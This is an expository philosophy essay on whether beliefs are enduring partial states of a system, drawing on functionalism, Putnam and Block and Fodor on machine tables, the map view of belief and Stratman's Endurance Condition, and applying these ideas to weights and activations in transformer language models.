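# Beliefs as Enduring Partial States, and Whether AI Systems Have Them

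## What a belief is, and how a neural network holds information

A belief can last for decades in a person who hardly ever thinks about it. A woman who learned at school that kangaroos are marsupials still believes it on a day when she hasn't thought about it. *Connectionism, Eliminativism, and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) uses this example to argue that a belief cannot be a passing pattern of activity in a neural network.

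Since her schooldays the woman has slept thousands of nights, changed jobs, been in many moods, learned a great deal and forgotten much of it. Her overall mental state this morning is probably unlike any she has been in before. Yet anyone who knows her would say that she believed this about kangaroos ten years ago and still does. Something about her has stayed the same, but it is hard to say what.

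### Standing beliefs and occurrent thoughts

Philosophers use the word "belief" more broadly than most people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006) defines it as the attitude a person has when they take something to be the case or regard it as true. This includes creeds and convictions, but also ordinary things, such as that there is a coffee mug on the desk. The word doesn't imply doubt, and a person can believe something without ever having reflected on it.

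People believe propositions, and a proposition is what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition, so an English speaker and a German speaker can hold the same belief. Belief is one of several propositional attitudes, along with hope, doubt, fear and desire, and different people can take different attitudes to the same proposition. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives a practical reason to distinguish concepts, propositions and attitudes in AI systems. Suppose an engineer finds that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system. The system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and the engineer can't tell which from the concepts alone. Even after identifying the proposition, the engineer still has to find out whether it is a goal, a belief or a mere supposition.

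The woman had her belief about kangaroos all morning, while she was doing other things. A belief that someone has even when not thinking about it is a standing belief (many authors write "dispositional belief"). An occurrent thought is a thought or judgment that is happening now. The difference is like that between salt's being soluble, which is true even of dry salt in a cupboard, and its actually dissolving. If a child asks the woman this afternoon whether kangaroos are marsupials, she will have the thought for a second or two, but her belief will remain after the thought ends. So a standing belief must be something that can be present when the thought is absent.

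Some writers call the passing thought an "occurrent belief", while Chalmers prefers "judgment". The choice of term matters because, on a strict view of beliefs as dispositions, the thought is a manifestation of the belief, not the belief itself.

Some standing beliefs don't seem to have been stored individually. A person who believes that there are eight planets presumably also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end, and nobody has learned all of those one at a time. Philosophers who think of beliefs as stored items usually reply that the mind stores the first belief and can quickly derive the others, which are therefore only implicit. But quickness comes in degrees, so there is no sharp line between what a person implicitly believes and what she could merely work out. The kangaroo belief is an easier case because she learned it when somebody told her.

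### Four accounts of what has lasted

Functionalists answer the question about the woman by pointing to a belief's causal role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Functionalism* (2004), they hold that a mental state's type depends on its causal relations to sensory stimulation, other mental states and behaviour, not on its material. Similarly, a hard drive can be plastic or steel as long as it does a hard drive's job. A belief typically arises from perception or inference, and it typically leads to sincere assertion and, together with a desire, to an intention to act. For the kangaroo belief to have lasted, the woman must have been in some state able to play that role the whole time.

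Representationalists hold that believing something also requires an inner state that represents it, and that this representation must be available for use in reasoning. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2018), in *Against Dispositionalism*, defend a version in which beliefs are relations to structured mental representations, and psychology's task is to find the generalisations about how people acquire, store and change beliefs. The philosopher Jerry Fodor took the representations to be sentences in an inner "language of thought". On this account, the woman has kept her belief because a representation with the content *kangaroos are marsupials* has stayed in her memory, where she can retrieve it.

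Dispositionalists hold that believing something is having the right pattern of dispositions, or tendencies to respond in certain ways under certain conditions, however the brain produces them. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, includes tendencies to feel and to infer as well as to act. The woman would answer "yes" to the child, would be astonished to see a kangaroo lay an egg, and would assume that a newly discovered kangaroo species she heard about was also a marsupial. Her belief has lasted if she has kept enough of this pattern, which can fade gradually. Schwitzgebel gives the example of forgetting the surname of a college roommate's best friend. At first he could recall it, later he could only have picked it out from alternatives, and eventually it was gone, with no precise moment at which the belief ended.

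Interpretivists explain belief in terms of how an observer interprets behaviour. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes a strategy for predicting what something will do. The observer treats it as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and expects it to act to further its goals in the light of those beliefs. Dennett counts any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in abundance as a believer in the fullest sense. He also insists that belief is perfectly objective, since the strategy either works on a given system or does not. On this account, the kangaroo belief has lasted if the best interpretation of the woman's conduct has continued to include it.

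These four accounts overlap. Fodor was both a functionalist and a representationalist, Dennett's interpretivism is compatible with functionalism, and one can read a dispositionalist as a functionalist who defines belief by its effects but not its causes. They differ on what must have persisted inside the woman's head. A representationalist needs a particular content to have remained stored there. A dispositionalist or an interpretivist can allow that her brain reorganised itself completely, provided that she still responds as she did. The difference is hard to notice for an ordinary adult, because all four accounts imply that she has believed it for years. It starts to matter for a system that answers questions about kangaroos well but is built very differently.

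### Units, weights and activations

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple units, often called neurons, arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a number called its weight. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that a unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the total and passes the answer to the next layer.

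A unit with two incoming connections can show the difference between weights and activations. Suppose the weights are 2 and −3, and the unit applies a common function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If the incoming numbers are 1 and 0.5, the total is 2 × 1 − 3 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the unit outputs 0.5. If the second incoming number rises to 1, the total is −1 and the unit outputs zero. The unit's output, called its activation, changed while its weights stayed the same. A large network does the same thing with billions of weights, and the temporary numbers it computes while processing an input are called activations.

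A program sets the weights by training the network. It runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. Over millions or billions of examples, these adjustments turn a network that produces noise into one that does its task well. Developers then usually stop training and release the network, and ordinary use does not change the weights after that.

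When a network answers questions about kangaroos correctly, it does so because of the values its weights reached during training. Text that mentioned kangaroos changed some of those weights slightly, and no programmer wrote anything about kangaroos into the network.

### Language models

A language model is a neural network whose training task is to predict text. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next,

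$$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \ldots, \text{token}_{i-1}),$$

so that after "To be or not to" it should give "be" a high probability. To write a whole answer, the software around the model picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence, and so on until the answer is complete. The text that the model has to go on at any point, including whatever it has itself produced so far, is its context.

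A model trained only to predict text from the internet can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of good answers and then on human rankings of its responses. This training changes the weights again before the public uses the model.

Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. It begins by turning each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector for "bank" starts out the same whether the passage is about rivers or money, and the layers then adjust it to fit the context. A standard layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, so that the vector for "it" can take on information from the noun that "it" refers to. The second part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, is a small network of the kind described above, and it works on each position separately.

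The running vector at each position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out what one layer does to it. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it arrives at layer $\ell$, then

$$h'_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_{\ell} = h'_{\ell} + \text{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell}).$$

(This leaves out some rescaling.) The attention part reads the stream and adds its result, then the MLP reads the new total and adds its own. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) traces the name to the fact that a layer adds to its input rather than replacing it. By the last layer, the stream is therefore the original token vector plus everything the layers have added. What an early layer adds can remain available to all later layers unless a later addition cancels it. This is a kind of persistence, but it lasts only as long as the computation.

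Suppose the context is "Kangaroos are a kind of". The stream at the final position starts as the vector for "of", which has nothing to do with animals. Attention in various layers brings in information from the position of "Kangaroos". The MLPs, which Barez and colleagues describe as often retrieving facts, add whatever training has associated with kangaroos. If this works, the final vector gives a high probability to "marsupial", or to its first piece. This is only an outline, and it takes experiments to find out what happens inside a given model.

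The weights stay fixed while the network answers the question about kangaroos, and they are the same for different users. The network computes new activations for each input, and they are discarded once the software no longer needs them. The context grows token by token during a conversation, and the next conversation normally starts with a new one. Developers can also store text outside the network, where it can persist across many conversations. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, discuss "language agents", programs that save a model's observations and plans as ordinary sentences in a file and later feed the relevant ones back into its context.

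Chalmers applies the distinction in the kangaroo example to neural networks, suggesting that occurrent attitudes would be in the activations and standing ones in the weights. The timing seems right for activations, which come and go much as thoughts do. The claim about weights needs more work, because the weights all endure together, and the complete set of them is no more a belief about kangaroos than the woman's whole brain is. If a model has a standing belief that kangaroos are marsupials, that belief must be something narrower, which could survive changes to the rest of the weights and which the model could lose while most of the rest stayed the same.

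Researchers disagree about whether "belief" is the right word for anything in a language model. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) finds that it is useful to describe highly capable models as holding beliefs, and that inferred beliefs tend to predict a model's outputs better the more capable the model is. That is close to what an interpretivist requires, but a representationalist would also want to know what is inside the model. On the sceptical side, Millière and Buckner point out that a model's answers can shift with the wording of a prompt, which makes it harder to credit the model with stable beliefs.

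The first question is whether a belief can be an enduring partial state, which is a condition on only some of a system's features that can continue to hold while the others change. The second is whether a language model has such states and, if so, whether any of them should be called beliefs.

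## Total states and partial states

The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the phrase "total state" an exact meaning in the 1960s, when he proposed that a mind is a kind of abstract machine. His essay *The nature of mental states* (Putnam, 1975; first published in 1967) begins with the probabilistic automaton, a device with a finite list of states and a table. For every state and every combination of sensory inputs, the table gives the probability of each possible next state and each possible output. If a system has states related in this way, the table describes its functional organisation. The system's total state is the state on the list that it is in at a given moment.

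Doyle (1982), in *The Foundations of Psychology*, gives the example of a soda machine that charges ten cents and takes nickels and dimes. The machine needs only two states, and all its probabilities are 0 or 1.

| State | A nickel arrives | A dime arrives |
|---|---|---|
| S0 (nothing paid) | go to S5 | give a soda, stay in S0 |
| S5 (five cents paid) | give a soda, go to S0 | give a soda and a nickel, go to S0 |

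The table leaves out the gears and circuits. S5 is whatever condition makes the machine respond as the second row describes, and it could be the position of a lever in one machine and a voltage in another. This appealed to Putnam because he thought a mammal and an octopus could both be hungry even if hunger was chemically different in their brains.

Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, uses a similar Coke machine to explain the simplest form of the theory, in which each type of mental state is one of the states in the table. The machine's two states would then be desires for two different sums of money. The machine is only an illustration, since the theory is about vastly larger tables. Block and Fodor (1972), in *What Psychological States are Not*, attack this version. On their reading, every organism with a psychology has one best description as an automaton, and each of its psychological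 states is identical with one machine table state under that description. Putnam's own hypothesis about pain was looser, since he suggested that an organism is in pain when some of its sensory inputs fall within a certain subset.

If the simple version were true, the woman's belief that kangaroos are marsupials would be the condition of her whole mind, so she would lose it as soon as anything else in her mind changed.

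### Why a belief is not one entry in the table

An automaton is in exactly one of its states at a time, but a person can be worried, thirsty and halfway through a sum at once. Block and Fodor point out that what someone does may depend jointly on what she is feeling and thinking at the time. A machine table can represent one state leading to another, but not two states that hold at the same time and jointly produce an action.

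Suppose a person could hold or lack each of 100 beliefs independently of the rest. A single table would need a separate state for every combination, which makes 2^100 states, or more than 10^30. She would have the kangaroo belief in half of those states, so no single state would be that belief.

Block and Fodor suggest modelling an organism as several automata that run in parallel and send each other signals. They add that an algorithm can convert any such group into one equivalent automaton. For example, three automata with two states each become one automaton with eight states, each of which specifies the states of all three. Block and Fodor deny, however, that the group and the single automaton could both be the best description of the organism.

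Block and Fodor also argue from the difference between standing beliefs and occurrent thoughts. A machine can be in any state in its table, so every such state is a possible occurrent state. A defender of the theory might say that having a disposition means having a certain state in one's table, and that manifesting it means being in that state. This works for speaking French, because a person who speaks French is sometimes speaking French. But English has no "is believing that kangaroos are marsupials" to go with "believes that kangaroos are marsupials", and Block and Fodor conclude that many dispositional states are not possible occurrent states.

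This argument relies heavily on English grammar. Block and Fodor concede that psychologists might one day find reason to recognise an occurrent, perhaps unconscious, state of believing something. They also allow that a belief might correspond to an abstract property of the whole table. In their deliberately far-fetched example, an organism believes that the sun is 93,000,000 miles away if and only if the first n columns of its table contain only odd integers.

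Comparing two creatures raises a different problem. Two table states are the same only if they have the same outputs and the same successors, with the same probabilities. So if one person is most likely to say "damn" on stubbing a toe and another is most likely to say "darn", they are in different states, and on this theory they have different types of pain. A difference in one state can also make other states different. Suppose a second soda machine is like Doyle's except that it keeps the change when a customer who has already paid a nickel puts in a dime. Its S5 differs from the original S5 because its output differs. Since a nickel takes each machine from S0 to S5, their S0 states have different successors and so differ too. The machines now have no state in common, although each has a state in which five more cents are due. Block and Fodor make the general point that if a machine can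 get from any state to any other, then two machines that do not share all their states share none.

Block and Fodor's last two arguments rely on a machine table being a list. A list of the beliefs a person could have seems impossible to finish, since it would include that 1 + 1 = 2, that 2 + 2 = 4, that 3 + 3 = 6 and so on. This argument sets aside the limits of memory and lifespan, which a critic could refuse to do because an actual brain only ever holds finitely many beliefs. The second argument, about structure, is harder to avoid. Believing that kangaroos *and* koalas are marsupials is related to believing that kangaroos are, but a list would give these beliefs two unrelated entries. Sentences are also unlimited in number and related to one another, because speakers build them by applying rules repeatedly to a fixed vocabulary. Block and Fodor think that psychological states are similar.

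### A belief as a set of total states

Block and Fodor's conclusion is quite narrow. They accept that people may be probabilistic automata and that psychological states may correspond to what they call computational states, which are any states that one can characterise by a machine's inputs, outputs and table states. This class is very broad and includes, for example, the state of having just run through a computation involving 372 table states.

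They mention a more specific possibility in a footnote, that each machine table state might correspond to a conjunction of psychological states. They don't develop it, but it leads directly to a definition of a partial state. If one total state amounts to believing that kangaroos are marsupials, being hungry and remembering a telephone number, then many other total states also include the kangaroo belief, combined with different moods and memories. The belief corresponds to the set of all total states that include it.

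Let *S* be the set of all total states that a system could be in, and let *s*(*t*) be its total state at time *t*. A partial state *P* is a set of total states, and the system is in *P* whenever its current total state is a member:

$$P \subseteq S, \qquad \text{the system is in } P \text{ at } t \iff s(t) \in P.$$

Suppose a system has three components, each of which is either 0 or 1. It has eight total states: 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111. The condition "the first component is 1" picks out four of them,

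$$P = \{100,\ 101,\ 110,\ 111\}.$$

If the system passes through the states 100, 101, 111 and 110, its total state changes at every step and never repeats, but it stays in *P* throughout. The woman's belief could last through her changes of mood and job in the same way, although a belief needs more than her total state staying in one set to endure.

The definition removes the difficulty about simultaneous states, because a system can be in many partial states at once. When this system is in state 101, its first and third components are both 1, and these two facts can jointly determine what it does next. The definition also allows different systems to have something in common. The two soda machines share no table state, but each can be in a condition where a nickel will produce a soda.

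Sets capture some of the structure that Block and Fodor wanted. If *A* is the set of total states in which someone believes that kangaroos are marsupials, and *B* is the set in which she believes that koalas are, then the overlap of *A* and *B* contains the states in which she believes both. "Or" works differently. A detective can believe that the butler or the gardener did it without believing that it was the butler or believing that it was the gardener. So he believes the "or" statement in more states than those in which he believes one half or the other. Negation is also different, because failing to believe something is not the same as believing that it is false. Sets of total states therefore do not always combine in the way that the contents of beliefs do.

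Putnam considered something close to this definition and later rejected it. A set of total states is the same thing as a disjunction of them ("100 or 101 or 110 or 111"). Murphy (2025), in *Functionalism vs Materialism*, quotes a later essay in which Putnam recalls claiming that psychological states are "Turing states or disjunctions of Turing states". He calls the claim "essentially wrong" and attributes the mistake to a reductionist outlook.

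But Putnam was giving up a theory of what a psychological state is in every creature that has it. The definition of a partial state supports the more modest claim that a particular system's having a belief may correspond to a set of that system's total states. Another system could have the same belief through a completely different set. Something other than these sets must make it the same belief in both systems, perhaps a causal role or a pattern of dispositions.

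Another objection comes from Block and Fodor, who discuss theories that equate each psychological state with a disjunction, or list, of physical or behavioural states. They point out that the same behaviour can express different psychological states at different times. If shouting were on the lists for both anger and excitement, everyone who shouted would be both angry and excited. This problem is serious when the lists contain fragments such as shouting, but less so when they contain total states, because any internal difference between an angry shout and an excited one will appear in the total state. That leaves cases in which the difference lies outside the person. Putnam himself held that what someone's thought is about can depend on her surroundings as well as her internal condition. If he is right, a set of internal states captures only the internal side of a belief.

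### Machines with separable memory

Doyle's paper shows why the distinction matters to people who build computers. In a finite-state machine, the kind a machine table describes, each state is atomic, so nothing in the table records that states 17 and 18 have anything in common. A Turing machine improves on this a little because it can keep different pieces of work on different parts of its tape, but a finite-state machine still controls the tape.

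A random access machine, which is much closer to a modern computer, has a long array of memory cells and a numbered list of instructions. Each operation changes only a bounded part of the machine, typically a couple of cells and the counter that tracks the next instruction. Every other cell keeps its contents, so if cell 40 contains a 7, it will still contain a 7 until an operation writes to it.

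An engineer could still describe such a machine with a single table if its memory were finite. With a thousand cells holding one digit each, the table would need at least 10^1000 states. The table would be accurate, but nobody could tell from its list of states that the machine had cells.

Doyle extends this to artificial intelligence programs that revise their own beliefs. Some of them use rules called reasons. Under a reason, if the program's current state contains certain components and lacks certain others, it must also contain some further component. For instance, a program that has "Tweety is a bird" and lacks "Tweety cannot fly" might have to add "Tweety can fly". The rule applies in every total state that meets the condition, whatever else the program has in memory, so it is a rule about partial states. Doyle also speculates that the human mind may be a decomposable system of this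 kind, in which most of one's mental state carries over automatically from one moment to the next. This would explain how a person can keep a belief while attending to other things, without any effort to preserve it.

### A partial state need not be a part

Some partial states are states of a physical part of the system, as when a memory cell contains a 7, but others have no corresponding part.

A company's solvency is an everyday example. Suppose a company is solvent when its assets are worth more than its debts. It can stay solvent for years while the balance of every one of its accounts changes. Solvency is a condition on the accounts taken together, so no single account contains it.

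The same thing can happen with the numbers in a neural network. Suppose that two units have activations *x*₁ and *x*₂, and that something else in the network takes a weighted sum of them using the weights **w** = (0.6, 0.8). When the activations are (1, 2), it gets

$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 2 = 2.2.$$

When they are (5, −1), it gets

$$0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times (-1) = 2.2.$$

Both activations have changed a lot, and one has changed sign, but the reading is the same. The pairs of activations that give a reading of 2.2 form a straight line. This set of pairs is a partial state in the same sense as "the first component is 1".

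A more realistic condition is that the reading is above a threshold, such as 2. This covers everything on one side of a line, so the system can drift far in most directions without leaving the partial state. Researchers who train probes on language models often look for conditions of this kind, with thousands of activations instead of two.

Neither unit holds the reading on its own. An experimenter who knew only that *x*₁ was 5 could not rule out any reading. She also could not remove the reading without changing at least one of the units. So evidence that a belief has no location of its own in a brain or network does not show that the system lacks the corresponding partial state.

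Some beliefs might not be stored. Doyle (1989), in *Constructive Belief and Rational Representation*, notes that programs in artificial intelligence commonly reconstruct some of their beliefs whenever they need them. A person's implicit beliefs about the number of planets could work the same way. Even before the question comes up, she is in a condition that would lead her to the answer. That condition is a partial state, though it involves her ability to do arithmetic as well as her memory of the planets. A representationalist might deny that it is a belief, and the definition leaves that open.

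### The triviality problem

The definition is far too broad, because it counts any set of total states as a partial state, however arbitrary. The system with three binary components has 8 total states and therefore 2⁸ = 256 sets of them. Apart from the empty set and the set of all eight, only 36 of these are conditions on one or two components. The other 218 depend on all three, and nobody would have a reason to mention many of them.

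If any set of total states counts as a partial state, it is very easy to define one that persists. For example, one set contains every total state the woman has been in since she learned about kangaroos. She has been in that partial state ever since, because the set was defined to include all those total states. The same method would produce an equally long-lasting partial state for someone who had forgotten all about kangaroos.

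Putnam later used this kind of freedom against his own earlier theory. *Computation Implementation Cognition* reconstructs the argument with a rock that is in a different complete physical state at each minute from 12:00 to 12:06. Call these states S0 to S6. Define *a* as "S0 or S2 or S4 or S6" and *b* as "S1 or S3 or S5". The rock then passes through *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, just as a simple automaton that alternates between two states would. If that is enough to implement the automaton, then implementing a computation is too easy to explain minds. Shagrir (2005), in *The rise and fall of computational functionalism*, holds Putnam largely responsible for the decline of the doctrine he founded. *A Critical Examination of Hilary Putnam's Refutation of Computational Functionalism* (2003), a Rutgers dissertation, finds severe problems in Putnam's argument.

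Requiring a causal role rules out the rock. Its states *a* and *b* were defined afterwards from what the rock happened to do, so they don't determine what would have happened if someone had kicked it at 12:03. The soda machine's table also covers coins that nobody inserts. If a customer had put in a dime while the machine was in S5, she would have received a soda and a nickel. So a useful partial state should affect what the system would do over a range of inputs, including ones it never receives.

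The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most functionalists now define mental states by their roles in a way that avoids machine tables, precisely because table states are total states. The method comes from David Lewis, who adapted it from Frank Ramsey (a Cambridge philosopher of the 1920s, not the co-author of the kangaroo paper). Block illustrates it with an absurdly simple theory on which pain is caused by pin pricks and causes worry and loud noises, while worry causes a wrinkled brow. Replacing the words "pain" and "worry" with variables gives

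$$\exists x_1 \exists x_2\,(x_1 \text{ is caused by pin pricks and causes } x_2 \text{ and loud noises, and } x_2 \text{ causes brow wrinkling}).$$

According to this theory, being in pain is being in a state that plays the role of *x*₁. A person can be in *x*₁ and *x*₂ at the same time, and neither has to be her total state.

A condition doesn't have to be tidy to have a causal role. If an engineer wires a lamp to light up whenever an odd number of the three components are 1, the set {001, 010, 100, 111} has a causal role in that system. This seems right, since the lamp does respond to that condition. But somebody has to decide which of a state's effects are part of its role. If every detail counted, the difference between saying "damn" and "darn" would again be enough to separate one person's pain from another's.

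Scientific laws offer one way to decide. Block and Fodor argue that scientists should group things together when doing so lets them state laws. Physicists classify particles by charge rather than by distance from the North Pole because there are fundamental laws about charge but none about that distance. Psychology has rough generalisations too. Doyle gives one, as an admitted simplification: if someone desires a result and believes that a certain method will achieve it, then other things being equal she desires to use that method. A partial state would be a good candidate for a belief if generalisations like this held for it.

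This test excludes the set of all the woman's total states since her schooldays, which supports no generalisation about what she infers or does. But the test can't be applied just by examining a set's physical properties. Doyle repeats Fodor's argument that matter can realise minds in so many ways that any statement linking a psychological state to physical ones would be wildly disjunctive. A set with no apparent physical pattern might therefore still be the one psychologists need.

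Simplicity is less reliable than it seems because it depends on how the components are described. "The first component is 1" seems much simpler than "an odd number of components are 1". But suppose someone relabels each state by writing 1 in the first place if the original state had an odd number of 1s and 0 if it did not, leaving the other two digits alone. The original labels can still be recovered, so no information is lost. In the new notation, the states originally labeled 001, 010, 100 and 111 are the ones that satisfy "the first component is 1", and the condition that used to be written that way has become "an odd number of components are 1".

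So a condition has to be simple relative to how the system works. Units in a neural network take weighted sums of their inputs, so another unit could respond to "0.6*x*₁ + 0.8*x*₂ is above 2" in one step. That is a good reason to treat it as a simple condition there, even though it mentions two activations. But then simplicity is mainly a sign of what the rest of the network can use, and the causal role is the more basic requirement.

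None of these constraints gives a sharp boundary. Doyle's definition of a possible mind had a similar problem. It was so general that it included the United States economy and *Hamlet*, each paired with a correct theory of how it is organised. He had mixed feelings about this, but thought the generality did no real harm because the work of a science is to draw distinctions within its subject. The definition of a partial state likewise provides a category that a belief could belong to, and only further conditions can pick out the beliefs.

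### Belief as a single map

One can accept all this and still doubt that the mind contains many separate beliefs. In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis considers that a person's beliefs may be more like a map than a collection of sentences. He takes the image from Ramsey, who described belief as a map by which we steer. A map of a town shows that the church is north of the river, that the station is nearer to the church than the school is, and thousands of other things. The cartographer did not write these down separately, and if she moves the church half an inch, many of them change at once. Lewis thinks the plural "beliefs" would then be misleading, because it would no more refer to separate items than the plural in "having the blues" does.

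Stalnaker's *Lewis on Intentionality* connects Lewis's work on the content of thought with questions about holism, the idea that mental states have their contents only as parts of a larger system. Stalnaker has long defended an account of belief in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. On this account, a believer has a set of possible worlds that her view leaves open, rather than a list of propositions. She believes a proposition when it is true in every world in that set.

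A small example shows how one state can account for many beliefs. Consider only whether kangaroos, koalas and platypuses are marsupials. There are eight combinations of answers, each a way the world might be rather than a state of the believer. Suppose the woman is sure that kangaroos and koalas are marsupials but has no idea about platypuses. Her map leaves two of the eight possibilities open. Each proposition about these animals corresponds to a set of possibilities, so there are 256 propositions, and 64 of them are true in both of the remaining possibilities. By being in one state, she believes all 64, including that at least two of the three animals are marsupials. If she then learns that platypuses are not marsupials, she rules out one possibility and believes 128 propositions, without having to store the 64 new ones separately.

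The map view fits the definition of a partial state without difficulty. If *M*(*s*) is the set of possible worlds that a person leaves open when she is in total state *s*, then believing a proposition *p* is the partial state

$$\{\, s \in S : M(s) \subseteq p \,\}.$$

So a supporter of maps and a supporter of stored sentences can agree that the kangaroo belief is a partial state but disagree about what underlies it. If the mind stores sentences, the belief could be much like the 7 in cell 40, a condition of one component that an operation could change without changing the others. On the map view, the single belief is an abstraction from a larger state, just as the fact that the church is north of the river is abstracted from the whole map. This disagreement bears directly on propositional modularity, the claim that beliefs are gained and lost separately.

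The map view easily explains how people can have endless implicit beliefs, like those about the number of planets. But Doyle objects that it also makes a person believe every logical consequence of what she believes, because anything that follows from a proposition is true in every world where the proposition is true. A child who accepted the axioms of arithmetic would thereby believe every theorem that follows from them, including those that mathematicians have spent centuries trying to prove. Doyle adds that the same treatment fails for desire. He can have conflicting desires, such as wanting to have his cake and eat it too, without thereby wanting nuclear war.

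Lewis and Stalnaker both replied that a person may have several maps she has never combined, and may use different ones on different occasions. She can then believe the axioms on one map without knowing a theorem that follows only when that map is combined with another. This reply does less to explain why someone might not know what follows from a single axiom. It also gives up part of what made the view distinctive, since a mind with many small maps would be quite similar to one that stored many separate beliefs.

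## What it takes for a belief to endure

A person is in a partial state at a moment, but the woman has believed that kangaroos are marsupials since her schooldays. An account of belief therefore also has to explain what it takes for a belief to last, regardless of whether her mind stores sentences or one large map. Some philosophers go further and hold that a state that could not last would not be a belief.

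In *The Limited Phenomenal Infallibility thesis*, Stratman (2022) uses the term "Endurance Condition" for the requirement that a mental state counts as a genuine belief only if it can endure beyond the moment when the person acquired it. In the technical sense used here, something endures if the whole of it is present at every moment of its existence, as a person's height is. Something perdures if it unfolds over time in earlier and later parts, as a football match does.

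Stratman argues that there are no occurrent beliefs, and so no infallible beliefs of the kind Terry Horgan and Uriah Kriegel defended. They had argued that certain introspective beliefs about one's own present experience, such as the belief that it feels like *this*, cannot be false. A belief of that sort happens at the same time as the experience, so it would have to be occurrent.

### Two arguments for the condition

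One argument starts from what beliefs explain:

1. It is a fundamental feature of beliefs that they play a certain causal role in everyday explanations of how people act and reason.
2. A belief can have this feature only if it is possible for the belief to endure.
3. So it must be possible for a belief to endure.

Premise 1 is about explanations such as "Jones goes to the fridge because he wants a beer and believes there is one in it." The premise is fairly safe, since it leaves open whether a belief is a disposition or a structure in the brain. To support premise 2, Stratman imagines a creature whose beliefs could not last. It would have to reacquire each belief whenever it needed it, which would take enormously complex mechanisms that we otherwise have no reason to posit. He also gives the example of Alex, who believes that grass is green, falls asleep, and says "yes" if someone asks her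 whether grass is green when she wakes up. The best explanation is that she never lost the belief.

Alex's case is good evidence that her belief lasted, but much weaker evidence that every belief must be able to last. A state that existed for only two seconds could still make Jones reach for the bottle, and it would explain the movement as well as a lasting state would.

The other argument goes through knowledge:

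1. Necessarily, a mental state counts as knowledge only if it is able to endure.
2. A person's belief that *p* and her knowledge that *p* are the same mental state.
3. If her knowledge must be able to endure, then her belief must be too, because they are the same state.
4. So a belief must be able to endure.

Stratman again uses sleep to support premise 1. If Alex lost her knowledge whenever she dozed off or thought about something else, she would have to recover it each time she acted on it, and human knowledge doesn't work like that. But Horgan and Kriegel think that people do have momentary knowledge of their own experiences, so they would reject this premise. The argument also covers only beliefs that amount to knowledge. A boy who believes that kangaroos lay eggs doesn't know that they do, so there is no knowledge for his belief to be identical with. To include his belief, Stratman would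 have to add the plausible premise that false beliefs are the same kind of state as true ones and can last in the same way.

### Beliefs that last only a moment

In *Conscious Belief*, Pitt (2016) asks, "Why can't there be temporary, non-persisting beliefs?" He describes someone who consciously accepts a thought and then immediately forgets it or changes her mind. If she acted on the thought in the meantime, it is hard to see why she wouldn't count as having believed it. His example is a person who believed for a moment that Donald Trump might be a serious candidate.

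Stratman replies that a belief must be able to endure but need not actually do so. A match that falls into a puddle before anyone strikes it was still able to light. In the same way, a belief that someone gives up after two seconds is genuine if it could have continued.

This saves the condition from the example, but the condition now depends heavily on what "able" means. Stratman says in a footnote, without defending the choice, that he means possible given the laws of nature. A more informative test would be to ask what would have happened if nothing had interfered. Suppose the person in Pitt's example had fallen asleep before coming to her senses. If she would have woken up still taking Trump seriously, for that moment she was in the same sort of state as the woman who believes that kangaroos are marsupials. If the idea would have vanished as soon as her attention moved on, it was only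 a passing thought. Both probably happen to people, and they might feel exactly the same at the time.

### Are there any occurrent beliefs?

The Endurance Condition rules out occurrent beliefs only if they cannot endure, so Stratman also argues that what people call an occurrent belief is really an event. He borrows Helen Steward's notion of temporal shape, the way a thing fills the time it occupies. Alex's being five feet tall is wholly present at noon and again at one o'clock, while her judging that grass is green unfolds over time, so it perdures.

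Marta Jorba had already questioned this distinction. Any stretch of time can be divided, so even a state that lasts an hour seems to have a first half and a second half. And some experiences, such as hearing a single held note, don't appear to change. Stratman replies that experience is constantly renewed even when its object stays the same, and that the distinction only needs to hold from the point of view of the person having the experience. But he accepts that standing beliefs don't feel like anything, so the second reply leaves it unclear how the way things feel could tell us what kind of thing a belief is.

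Stratman has a separate argument about counting beliefs. Suppose Jones mutters "there is beer in the fridge" all the way to the kitchen. If he has both a standing belief and an occurrent belief with this content, then there are two rival explanations for one walk. If he has only one belief, it must change from a state into an event, and states don't become events. In *Unconscious Belief and Conscious Thought*, Crane similarly says that an occurrent belief can no more be a dispositional belief than a breaking can be an instance of fragility. Stratman concludes that Jones has one belief and is also calling its content to mind.

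A representationalist can avoid this choice. On the account in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a stored belief becomes occurrent when something activates its content, for example by bringing it into working memory (the small store that holds what a person is currently dealing with). There is only one belief, and it remains a state when activated rather than becoming an event. In terms of partial states, let *P* be the set of total states in which Jones believes there is beer in the fridge, and *A* the set in which he is thinking about it. His belief is occurrent when his total state is in both sets. If the phone distracts him, his total state can leave *A* and stay in *P*.

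The arguments give good reason to think that the event of judging is not itself the belief, but they don't show that a belief can never be active, so they don't establish that there are no occurrent beliefs. Whether to call an active belief "occurrent" is mostly a choice of words. Horgan and Kriegel could restate their thesis as one about judgments, but, as Stratman points out, they would then have to explain how there can be knowledge without belief.

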